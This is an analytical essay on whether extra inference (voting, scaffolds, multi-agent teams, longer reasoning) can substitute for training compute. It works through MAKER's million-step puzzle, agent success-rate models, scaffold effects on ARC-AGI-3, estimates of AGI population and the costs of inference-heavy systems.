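It also assumes that errors are independent, and a high average success rate can hide correlated errors. Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time on nearly every step, but on ten steps out of a million the wording leads it to the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The average hardly changes, but if an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance of getting all ten steps right is about one in 2.5 million.

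Finally, the program has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle but hard for a paragraph of a contract. This is also why the steps have to be small, since two long answers will rarely match exactly. By the same formulas, if each step succeeds 99% of the time, the million-step job would cost more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000 steps per call as with one.

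### The million-step puzzle

Meyerson and colleagues tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. According to earlier work they cite, leading reasoning models could handle five or six discs but almost always failed with more.

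MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each call received the current position, the last move and a simple rule for finding the next one. The program required a lead of three votes before accepting a move. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often meant the model had become confused. MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

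The errors were nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting because the model kept misreading which disc was on top of a peg. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model could carry out a known procedure, which they supplied. The result is therefore strong evidence that a weak model can be made reliable, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model can plan.

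### When nobody knows the steps in advance

Some jobs, such as processing an insurance claim or closing a company's monthly accounts, follow written steps. In research, the next experiment usually depends on the result of the last one, and choosing that experiment may be the hardest part of the job.

A system's calls could also vote on the plan. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had some calls propose ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and others vote on the proposals. The system repeated this until the pieces were simple enough to solve, then combined the answers. With enough votes, it always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly and reached 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers. But people worked out how to split up multiplication centuries ago, and the model was trained on many explanations of it.

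For a new problem, voting on plans works only if the model proposes a good plan more often than any particular bad one. A model that lacks the key idea will probably favour a conventional plan, and voting will select that plan more reliably than a single call would. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split into small enough steps, or for which finding the split would take too much compute.

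This complicates the economic case for heavy inference. Research can justify a very large budget per task, but its steps are the hardest to specify. The steps of routine office work are often known, and although that work can't support a thousandfold increase in cost, voting on steps that are already reliable multiplies the cost by only about three.

Some scaffolds have agents debate the answer instead of voting on it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses a theory of error correction to explain MAKER's success, but the theory excludes debate because an agent's message can be persuasive and wrong.

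### How agents fail without a check at each step

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of what happens when an agent works through a long job alone. It has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the job would take a person. If T is the length of job it completes half the time, its success rate on a job of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

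Doubling the length of a job squares the agent's success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent can succeed 99% of the time only on jobs about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord thought this pattern suggested that long jobs consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

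Voting at each step would stretch this curve without changing its shape. With 99.9% success per step, T, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, is 693 steps. If errors are independent, requiring a three-vote lead at each step raises T to about 690 million steps.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure at any given moment is not constant but falls as the task continues. The formula becomes S(t) = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^κ), where κ is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table gives the resulting success rates for agents and people with the same T.

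| Length of job | Constant failure rate | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times T | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If agents fail less often later in a job because they have become familiar with it, splitting the job among new agents could do harm. Four new agents that each do a quarter of a job of length T would all succeed only 30% of the time, whereas one agent doing the whole job would succeed 50% of the time. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling failure rate, even if the rate on each task is constant. If that is the cause, splitting does no harm in itself. Either way, most of the benefit has to come from checking the parts, because splitting alone doesn't remove any errors.

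### Teams against single agents

A team of agents usually uses more compute than one agent, so a higher score doesn't show that the organisation helped. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of organisation from the effect of extra compute. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every system the same tools and the same maximum number of reasoning rounds.

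| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst's research) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
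| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The finance tasks were easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. It used up its budget on messages.

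Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That could favour weaker models, which fail more often and so have more room to improve. But the statistical model behind this threshold explains only 37% of the variation in held-out tests. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per system, and no team had more than four agents. The teams' reported overhead was also 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's tokens, so the budgets may not have been equal in practice.

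*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions that require linking several facts, and directly controlled the number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has read and written, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. M is produced from C, so it can't contain more information about the answer:

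I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This proves that an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. But real models overlook things in long texts, so a short, accurate summary may be more useful to them than the full record. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when a single agent uses its context badly. That makes their result a poor guide to jobs that take weeks, where the full record wouldn't fit in the context window.

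*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that work with a user, and concludes that using a team of agents needs to be justified by evidence.

The best evidence on whether a scaffold can compensate for a weaker model comes from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six programs that automatically design teams of agents. In most cases, the teams did worse than a majority vote over five answers from one model, and they cost up to ten times as much. Many of the elaborate designs amounted to repeated sampling. For example, half of the 14 final designs from one program simply ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

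A team designed by people did far better on a task that suited it, which was to search long tables of share prices and work out which investor reached a profit target first. One agent worked out the structure of the problem, others looked up prices and did the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code compared the results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5% at a similar cost to the five-answer vote. The open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1% to 36.1%, still well below GPT-5 without the team. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, kept making mistakes in the individual lookups and calculations, so its accuracy didn't improve.

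So the same scaffold widened the gap between the models. A weaker model may have more errors to remove, but it also has to do the individual steps well enough for the scaffold to help. This is a problem for the idea that last year's model can catch up if many calls to it are organised into one system, although the study did not test hundreds of votes per step.

### One model, two scaffolds

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest example of how much a scaffold can matter when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, published on the same day.

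| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider's scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Under the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

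OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

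Extra inference did not produce the gain in either case. On the games Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the better one. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra without any reasoning effort in OpenAI's scaffold beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. Someone who had seen only the standard results would have concluded that the model needed long reasoning to play well, when it mostly needed its memory. Capability therefore depends on the scaffold as well as on T and I, and an exchange rate measured with a bad scaffold can be very wrong.

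Whether the 99.9% should be credited to the model or the system depends on what the score is for. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as the model's own. This is defensible, because the scaffold contains no rules or strategies for the games, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Testing a model without that reasoning is a bit like testing a person who forgets their thoughts after every move. If the scaffold had included a program for solving mazes, the credit would belong partly to whoever wrote the program.

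But the scaffold isn't enough either, since Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help, though on a different set of games. Measuring the effect of training requires keeping the scaffold the same. With the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with a different one, which credits the model with the effect of the scaffold.

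The system's score is the one that matters for the ordinary-budget test, because customers pay for the whole system. Astra's best result with this scaffold also cost less than its best result with the standard one, so a scaffold like this improves what a single model can do in ordinary use and doesn't count as heavy inference. However, these are small, closed games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that a perfect score would amount to AGI.

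### General ability from a collection of limited agents

A system of models might be general even if no single model in it is. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, including services that develop new ones, without any single agent able to do everything. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, each of which falls short of AGI. The agents might work together as people do in a company, or trade in a market and use prices to decide what to do next.

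One objection is that a group lacks whatever all its members lack. If no agent in the drug-trial system understands why a comparison group is unsuitable, adding more agents of the same kind won't help.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which restates the patchwork idea, replies that general ability belongs to the network of agents and need not belong to any one of them. This is clearly possible for some abilities. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner even though no single employee can, and MAKER solved a 20-disc puzzle that GPT-4.1 mini can't reliably solve alone.

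However, in both examples every step is one that some member can do. The objection is wrong about abilities that can be assembled from smaller ones, but right about a step that nobody in the group can do. GPT-4o failed the share-price task at such a step, since it kept getting calculations wrong and better organisation couldn't correct them.

The patchwork idea is therefore more convincing for a collection of different models than for a million copies of one. A model trained on chemistry can supply what a model trained on law lacks, but copies have the same parameters and the same gaps, which they can fill only by learning something during the job. Astra did this on a small scale when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. It wrote its own maze solver and then extended it to handle moving guards, which required a model good enough to identify the tool it needed.

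A patchwork of specialised models also doesn't have to be inference-heavy. If each request goes only to the one or two models that can handle it, the compute used per task may stay close to the ordinary budget, even if the collection contains thousands of models. If such a patchwork were the first transformative AI, it would be neither a single strong model nor a weaker one run with heavy inference. It would count as heavy inference only if the agents needed long exchanges, repeated checks or many votes to work together.

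## How to model inference time as capability per token

Long reasoning, repeated attempts, votes and messages between agents all use tokens. A forecaster can therefore combine them into one number by asking how many tokens a system needs, in total, to do a job as well as a person. cash and Taylor proposed such a number in *Counting AGIs*:

capability per token = tokens a person needs for a task ÷ tokens the system needs for an equally good result

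A system with a capability per token of 1 uses tokens as efficiently as a person. At 0.001, it needs 1,000 tokens for each one a person would use. Cash and Taylor imagine such a model doing much the same things as a human worker, such as thinking to itself, looking things up, taking notes and writing a report. But it would have to do much more work, because it would keep having to correct unnecessary mistakes and might be worse at deciding what to do first.

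People don't work in tokens, so the top of the fraction is an estimate of how many words someone writes, reads and thinks on the job. On average, people type 52 words a minute, or 1.2 tokens a second, and read 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. Some estimates use ten tokens a second, a deliberately high figure for writing, thinking and speaking together. The choice of rate alone changes the result almost ninefold.

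### The formula and its correction

To estimate how many AGIs could run at once, cash and Taylor divide the available compute by the inference compute each AGI needs. For a system that is less efficient than a person, they print this version:

population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capability per token)

The formula adjusts for capability per token in the wrong direction. A capability per token of 0.001 makes the divisor 1,000 times smaller and the population 1,000 times larger, even though each AGI now needs 1,000 times as many tokens. The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula, since they discuss low capability per token as a reason for smaller populations.

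To derive the right version, let S be the FLOP per second that the cluster of chips can perform, f the FLOP the model uses per token, h the tokens per second that represent a person at work, and c the capability per token. The cluster generates S ÷ f tokens per second, and the equivalent of one person takes h ÷ c of them. Dividing one by the other gives S × c ÷ (h × f). The product h × f is the inference compute one AGI would use if it were as efficient as a person, so

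population = compute × capability per token ÷ inference per AGI at parity

For example, cash and Taylor take 2 × 10^29 FLOP as the largest training run likely to be possible before 2030. If that run lasts 100 days, the cluster performs 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per second, and the developer can then run the model on it. If an AGI at parity uses 10^15 FLOP per second, the usual estimate for the brain, the cluster can run 23 million AGIs. At a capability per token of 0.001, it can run 23,000. The printed formula would give 23 billion, nearly three times the number of people alive.

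The inference an AGI needs at parity is also very uncertain. Suppose GPT-4 uses about 10^12 FLOP per token. The 2030 training run is about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, and if developers split the increase equally between model size and training data, compute per token rises a hundredfold, to about 10^14 FLOP. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better algorithms would keep compute per token flat. He also treated one person as equivalent to only 100 tokens a minute.

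| One AGI at parity | FLOP per second | Population at parity | Population at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate | 10^15 | 23 million | 23,000 |
| 10 tokens a second, 100 times GPT-4's cost per token | 10^15 | 23 million | 23,000 |
| 10 tokens a second, GPT-4's cost per token | 10^13 | 2.3 billion | 2.3 million |
| 100 tokens a minute, GPT-4's cost per token | 1.7 × 10^12 | 14 billion | 14 million |

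The first two rows agree by coincidence. Moving from the top of the table to the bottom multiplies the population by 600, which nearly cancels the thousandfold penalty for low capability per token. All these AGIs would also work around the clock, so cash and Taylor suggest counting each one as three people who work eight hours a day.

### What missing training does to the population

The corrected formula takes capability per token as given. To apply it to a weaker model, we need to know how capability per token depends on training, which the exchange rate describes.

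Let d be the number of OOMs of training compute by which the model falls short of parity, and r the exchange rate, measured in FLOP. The model then needs 10^(r × d) times the inference compute. Its developer also has fewer chips. If both training runs last 100 days, a run with a hundredth of the compute comes from a cluster a hundredth of the size. Combining the two effects,

population = population at parity ÷ 10^((1 + r) × d)

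With an exchange rate of 1.5, a model two orders of magnitude short of parity needs 1,000 times the inference compute, or 10^18 FLOP per second for each AGI. Its cluster performs 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so it can run about 230 copies.

| Shortfall in training | Rate of 1 | Rate of 1.5 | Rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 million | 23 million | 23 million |
| 1 OOM | 230,000 | 73,000 | 23,000 |
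| 2 OOMs | 2,300 | 230 | 23 |
| 3 OOMs | 23 | Less than one | Less than one |

The bottom row is mostly hypothetical, because Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference to replace three orders of magnitude of training compute only where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm.

So even if the exchange rate holds, the number of human-level workers a weaker model can supply falls very quickly as the shortfall grows. With a shortfall of one OOM, the cluster could still, at any of the three rates, match the roughly 20,000 people who worked on AI software in the early 2020s. With a shortfall of two OOMs, it would match a large laboratory at best. Neither would affect ordinary employment much.

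The result depends on what makes up the two orders of magnitude. If better algorithms account for one of them and don't change the cost of running a model, the weaker model's cluster is only ten times smaller, and 2,300 copies can run at a rate of 1.5. The developer could also wait for a cluster big enough to train the parity model. That cluster could run 23,000 copies of the weaker model, but by then it could run 23 million copies of the parity model instead.

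### Tokens and FLOP

The figure of 230 copies comes from a calculation in FLOP. Capability per token gives a different number for the same model, because weaker models are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

By Davidson's rule of thumb, a model two OOMs short of parity uses a tenth as much FLOP per token as a model at parity. If it needs 1,000 times the FLOP to match a person, it needs 10,000 times the tokens. Its capability is then 0.001 per FLOP and 0.0001 per token. Under this rule, an exchange rate measured in tokens is half an OOM higher than the same rate measured in FLOP.

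Confusing capability per token with capability per FLOP can produce a tenfold error in either direction. Someone who combined 0.0001 with the larger model's compute per token would conclude that 23 copies could run. Someone who treated a rate of 1.5 from a study that counted tokens as a rate in FLOP would also be wrong, because 1,000 times the tokens would be only 100 times the FLOP, enough for 2,300 copies. An estimate based on the brain contains no tokens, so its factor has to be capability per FLOP.

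The number of tokens still affects how long a job takes. If an AGI needs 10,000 times as many tokens as a person, a week of human work takes it 4.3 billion tokens instead of 432,000. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would need 500 days to generate them in a single chain. The same tokens would take 12 hours if they were split into 1,000 separate attempts running in parallel. The formula gives the same population in both cases because it measures only total output, though most employers would value the faster AGI more.

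### What happens at large budgets

The simplest way to describe the trade-off between a model's capability and its inference time is to assign the model a fixed capability per token. If that value is 0.001 of a person's, the model matches a person when it has 1,000 times as many tokens and falls short with fewer. This description doesn't specify how well the model would do with 100 times as many.

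A fixed multiplier may also be right at one scale and wrong at another. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's comments on a draft of Davidson's study, gives an example from training. One paper compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. By the reviewer's formula, a transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about ten times as much, and one trained with 10^30 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with more than a hundred times as much. The advantage of better ways of using inference could also grow with scale, in which case measurements on short jobs would underestimate it for long ones.

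In three other descriptions, the value of inference depends on how much of it the model uses. Let m be the inference budget as a multiple of the ordinary budget, x = log₁₀ m that multiple in OOMs, and g the number of OOMs of training that the inference replaces.

- **Power law with a maximum:** g = x ÷ r, until g reaches a cap G. Every tenfold increase in inference is worth the same amount of training, and then suddenly nothing.
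- **Logarithmic gain that levels off:** g = G × (1 − e^(−x ÷ (r × G))). It begins at the same rate, but each tenfold increase is worth less than the one before.
- **Complementary inputs:** ½ ÷ √T + ½ ÷ √m = 1, where T is the model's training compute as a fraction of what parity takes at the ordinary budget. A shortage of either input leaves a deficit that the other can only partly make up.

The table compares them for an exchange rate of 1.5 and a cap of two OOMs. These constants and the square roots are only illustrative.

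| Inference budget | Power law with a maximum | Levelling off | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times ordinary | 0.67 OOMs | 0.57 OOMs | 0.45 OOMs |
| 100 times | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| 1 million times | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.60 |

In the complementary case, a model with half the training compute needs 2.9 times the ordinary amount of inference, and a model with a third needs 14 times. No amount of inference is enough for a model with a quarter. The first scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts also has such a limit.

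If effective training compute grows fifteenfold a year, a thousandfold inference budget gives a lead of 20 months under the power law, 13 months if the gain levels off, and six months if the inputs are complementary. Raising the budget to a millionfold adds about five months if the gain levels off and nothing in the other two cases. The lead therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than on the maximum inference budget.

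In the version above, parity is possible at the ordinary inference budget. If the complementary formula instead required a minimum amount of inference above that budget, it would describe the view that developers will have to push both training and inference to their limits.

### Which data would settle it

At ten times the ordinary budget, the three curves differ by only about 0.2 OOMs, which is less than the error in comparing commercial models whose training compute outsiders have to estimate. An experiment has to cover a much wider range of budgets to distinguish the curves.

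The best experiment would resemble Jones's work on Hex. A developer would train several models by the same method with different amounts of compute, then run them with the same scaffold on the same tasks, using inference budgets that span five or six orders of magnitude. If the gain from inference follows a power law up to a maximum, the equal-performance curve on logarithmic axes would be straight and then suddenly turn vertical. If the gain levels off gradually, the curve would bend from the start.

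If training and inference are complements, extra inference would help better-trained models more, and a comparison between models would show this. The gains have to be measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training, because percentage points can be misleading. A model that scores 2% and a model that scores 97% may both gain few points from a large improvement.

Existing results are mixed. Brown and colleagues found a roughly constant multiple of attempts within model families, which fits a power law but assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. In the comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each model answered only once, and the results suggest complementary inputs on scientific programming and the opposite on another benchmark. A power law may be right where answers are easy to check, and a curve with complementary inputs where the model has to get the work right by itself.

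An experiment should record both how often at least one attempt is correct and how often the system picks a correct one. If only the second rate levels off, the checker is the limit, and a better checker would raise that rate without further training.

It is much harder to distinguish a very poor exchange rate from no exchange at all. If a model fails all of 10,000 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 0.03%. The model might succeed on average once in 5,000 attempts, once in a billion or never, and forecasts based on these three possibilities would differ greatly.

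Long jobs make the problem worse. In the PaLM example, running a job that takes a person a week used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Testing a million-fold budget on 100 such jobs would take almost 20 times as much compute as training PaLM. For jobs that take a person an hour, it would take about half as much compute as training. Researchers have enough compute to measure the tradeoff over a wide range on short tasks, but will probably have to extrapolate for the long ones that matter most to the economy.

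### How forecasting models treat the trade

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the economic simulation behind his 2023 study, has a parameter that caps the reduction in training compute that longer thinking can make up for. As evidence for this trade-off, he cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

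He also included it because a very large training run leaves spare compute for running the model. His best guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP and running one copy would take 10^16 FLOP per second. Under these and some other assumptions, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first.

Davidson gives two examples of trading inference compute for training compute, and they imply different rates. In the first, 100 times the thinking makes up for a training run ten times too small, a rate of 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference per OOM of training. In the second, a developer trains a model with 10^34 FLOP instead of 10^36, runs it on enough compute for 100 billion full AGIs, and gets the output of one billion. Here two OOMs of inference replace two of training, a rate of 1. Davidson thought the trade could reduce the training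 needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more.

Including the trade brings his best-guess dates forward by about five years. In his simple calculation without AI automation, effective training compute grows by about half an OOM a year on average, so five years of growth is about 2.5 OOMs, near the top of his range. If it grew by 1.18 OOMs a year, saving 2.5 OOMs would bring the dates forward by only about two years.

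Davidson ranked the cap on the trade seventh among the model's parameters by effect on takeoff speed, meaning the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. If extra inference brings both dates forward by similar amounts, it can make AGI arrive much sooner while barely changing the interval. The ranking is also rough. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial".

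The version of Davidson's draft that the reviewer saw had the trade between training and inference compute switched off. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues for switching it on, because developers would almost certainly make the trade and the results were very sensitive to it. Davidson had written that experiments supported the trade over at least a few orders of magnitude, but no further without new tricks, while theory seemed to allow it more or less indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between experiment and theory, because in the reviewer's own theoretical model the trade stopped at about three orders of magnitude. That limit agrees with the estimates for easily checked work and is higher than those for most language tasks.

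The reviewer also doubted that such a simulation could represent a trick like chain of thought, which looked more like a new way of working than a gain in efficiency. Reasoning models have partly confirmed this doubt, since a little additional training let them make good use of budgets that earlier models largely wasted. That changes the exchange rate and the cap in the formulas above, but the Full Takeoff Model treats algorithmic progress only as a multiplier on compute.

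Aschenbrenner estimated more directly, in a table, how much an AI would gain from thinking for longer. As cash and Taylor read it, a working week of thought would be worth about two OOMs of training. At his 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens. If an ordinary chatbot answer is a few hundred tokens, that is about three OOMs more inference, so his exchange rate is about 1.5 OOMs of inference per OOM of training. This is a reasonable middle value, but the table doesn't show which models could use 240,000 tokens productively, and most chatbots of the time couldn't.

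Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of job an AI system completes half the time, have to make a similar assumption, because the horizon depends on how much inference the system was allowed. Redwood Research guesses, for illustration, that a job twice as long takes eight times the compute, or four times as much per hour of human work. If a model matches a person's efficiency on a one-day job, its capability per token on a job of L days would then be 1 ÷ L². A developer willing to use 1,000 times the compute per hour of work could extend the horizon to about 32 days, or five doublings, with no further training. A trend line would miss this gain if it were fitted to results at ordinary inference budgets, and would attribute some of it to better models if the budgets rose over time.

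### Why one average misleads

cash and Taylor expected AI to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, even at the point where it counts as AGI. They suggested treating the system as AGI if its capability per token averages about 1. The trouble is that an ordinary average hides the tasks that use most of the compute.

Suppose the drug-trial analysis has three parts, each of which takes a person 100,000 tokens. The figures for capability per token are made up.

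| Part of the job | Capability per token | Tokens the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | 10 | 10,000 |
| Cleaning the records | 1 | 100,000 |
| Choosing a comparison group | 0.001 | 100 million |

The simple average is 3.7, which sounds superhuman. But the model needs about 100 million tokens for a job that takes a person 300,000, so its capability per token on the whole job is 0.003. The right calculation uses a harmonic mean, which averages the number of tokens needed instead of the capability:

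capability per token for the job = 1 ÷ (w₁ ÷ c₁ + w₂ ÷ c₂ + …)

Here w is the share of a person's tokens that each part takes, and c is the model's capability per token on that part. Doubling capability per token on choosing the comparison group nearly halves the total tokens, while doubling it on writing the report barely changes them. If the model can't choose a comparison group at all, its c for that part is zero, so its capability on the whole job is also zero, and a person would have to choose the group.

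The same applies to a population of AGIs. With these figures, the 2030 cluster could do the work of 230 million report writers, 23 million data cleaners or 23,000 people choosing comparison groups. Averaging the three numbers wouldn't help an employer. A total for the economy would also need weights, and it isn't obvious which to use. *Takeoff speeds report* divides jobs into their smallest subtasks, so that AI either can or can't do each one, and weights each task by the share of wages people earned doing it in 2020. Those weights suit a forecast of economic output, but the cost of running the system depends on tokens.

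*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests a better picture, a topographic map of intellectual work. A region's area is the size of its market, and its altitude is how hard the work is for AI compared with people, measured in OOMs of training. More training raises the water level everywhere. Extra inference would raise it unevenly, perhaps by three or four OOMs over formal proofs and barely at all over negotiations.

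Davidson's best-guess settings show how much this could matter. AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them after 10^36, and Davidson's code puts the 50% mark at about 5 × 10^33. Interpolating between these points, an AI trained with 10^34 effective FLOP can perform about 56% of tasks. If extra inference were worth two OOMs of training on every task, this AI could perform all of them. If it were worth only half an OOM on the tasks still out of reach, the AI could perform only about 67%.

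An AI that can do only part of the work could still have an enormous effect. In the simplified economy Davidson uses to explain his model, automating two-thirds of tasks would raise output at least threefold, because people could concentrate on the remaining third. With unlimited copies of the AI, output could rise up to 27-fold before the work left to people limited it. But getting close to that limit would take a very large number of copies, and far fewer could be run of a weaker model that needs 1,000 times the compute for each one.

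## What an inference-heavy system costs and how many could run

An AI system will spread through ordinary work only if it costs less than the people who do that work now. For a single job, the condition is

(tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate < cost of having a person do the job

Dividing by the success rate covers the attempts that fail, provided someone notices that they failed.

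The drug-trial analysis takes an expert a week, which costs $2,000 at $50 an hour. An ordinary run that uses as many tokens as the expert would (432,000) costs about $9 at an illustrative price of $20 per million. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on their longest tasks, which would put the run at $60. The $60 figure is probably more realistic, because providers also charge for the text an agent rereads at each step.

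| Inference budget | Tokens written | Cost at $20 per million | Cost if ordinary use is 3% of the expert's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 432,000 | $9 | $60 |
| 100 times | 43 million | $864 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 times | 432 million | $8,640 | $60,000 |

Under the first estimate, the model stays cheaper than the expert up to about 230 times the ordinary budget. Under the second, the limit is 33 times, or about 17 times if half the results are unusable. Neither estimate includes the cost of checking the results, which is over $8,000 if an expert spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 runs.

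### Work that can bear a high price

Nobody would pay $60,000 for a week of bookkeeping, because a person would do it for far less. For research, the better comparison is the value of the result, which may be something no person could produce at any wage. A company that has already paid for a drug trial might well spend $60,000 to avoid misreading it. A budget of $6,000 could be reasonable for jobs in between, such as searching a bank's software for security holes, where one mistake is expensive.

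Whether heavy inference is worth paying for also depends on how often people can use the result. Each customer email needs its own answer, so heavy inference is a bad way to write them. But a proof, a drug design or a computer program can be used many times. If a program takes $60,000 of inference to write and has a million users, the inference costs six cents per user.

AI research has both advantages, since every later model can use a better training method and the workforce is small. Matching 20,000 researchers at $1,000 an hour would cost $40 billion a year, by the earlier estimate. Anthropic already spends at close to that rate on compute and infrastructure, with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It couldn't put all of that into running AI researchers, because it also has to train models and serve customers.

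### How long the price stays high

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, warns that forecasters who extrapolate the length of tasks AI can do are leaving out the cost. He divides the cost of a task by the hours a person would need to do it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a person would cost, on the longest tasks it could do with a 50% success rate. If that pattern continues, the longest tasks AI can do will cost too much to be practical.

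Redwood Research disagrees, because its 3% figure is for tasks at the same limit and it finds no increase over time. Ord's examples are also 2025 models.

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that he looks only at models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, as smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips and serving software improve. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath became about three times cheaper in eight months, which is a fivefold fall per year. In Epoch's example, the first AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

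In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks. They found that the price of reaching a given score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores was possible only with more expensive models. The first system to reach a new level may therefore be very expensive even while reaching lower levels gets cheaper.

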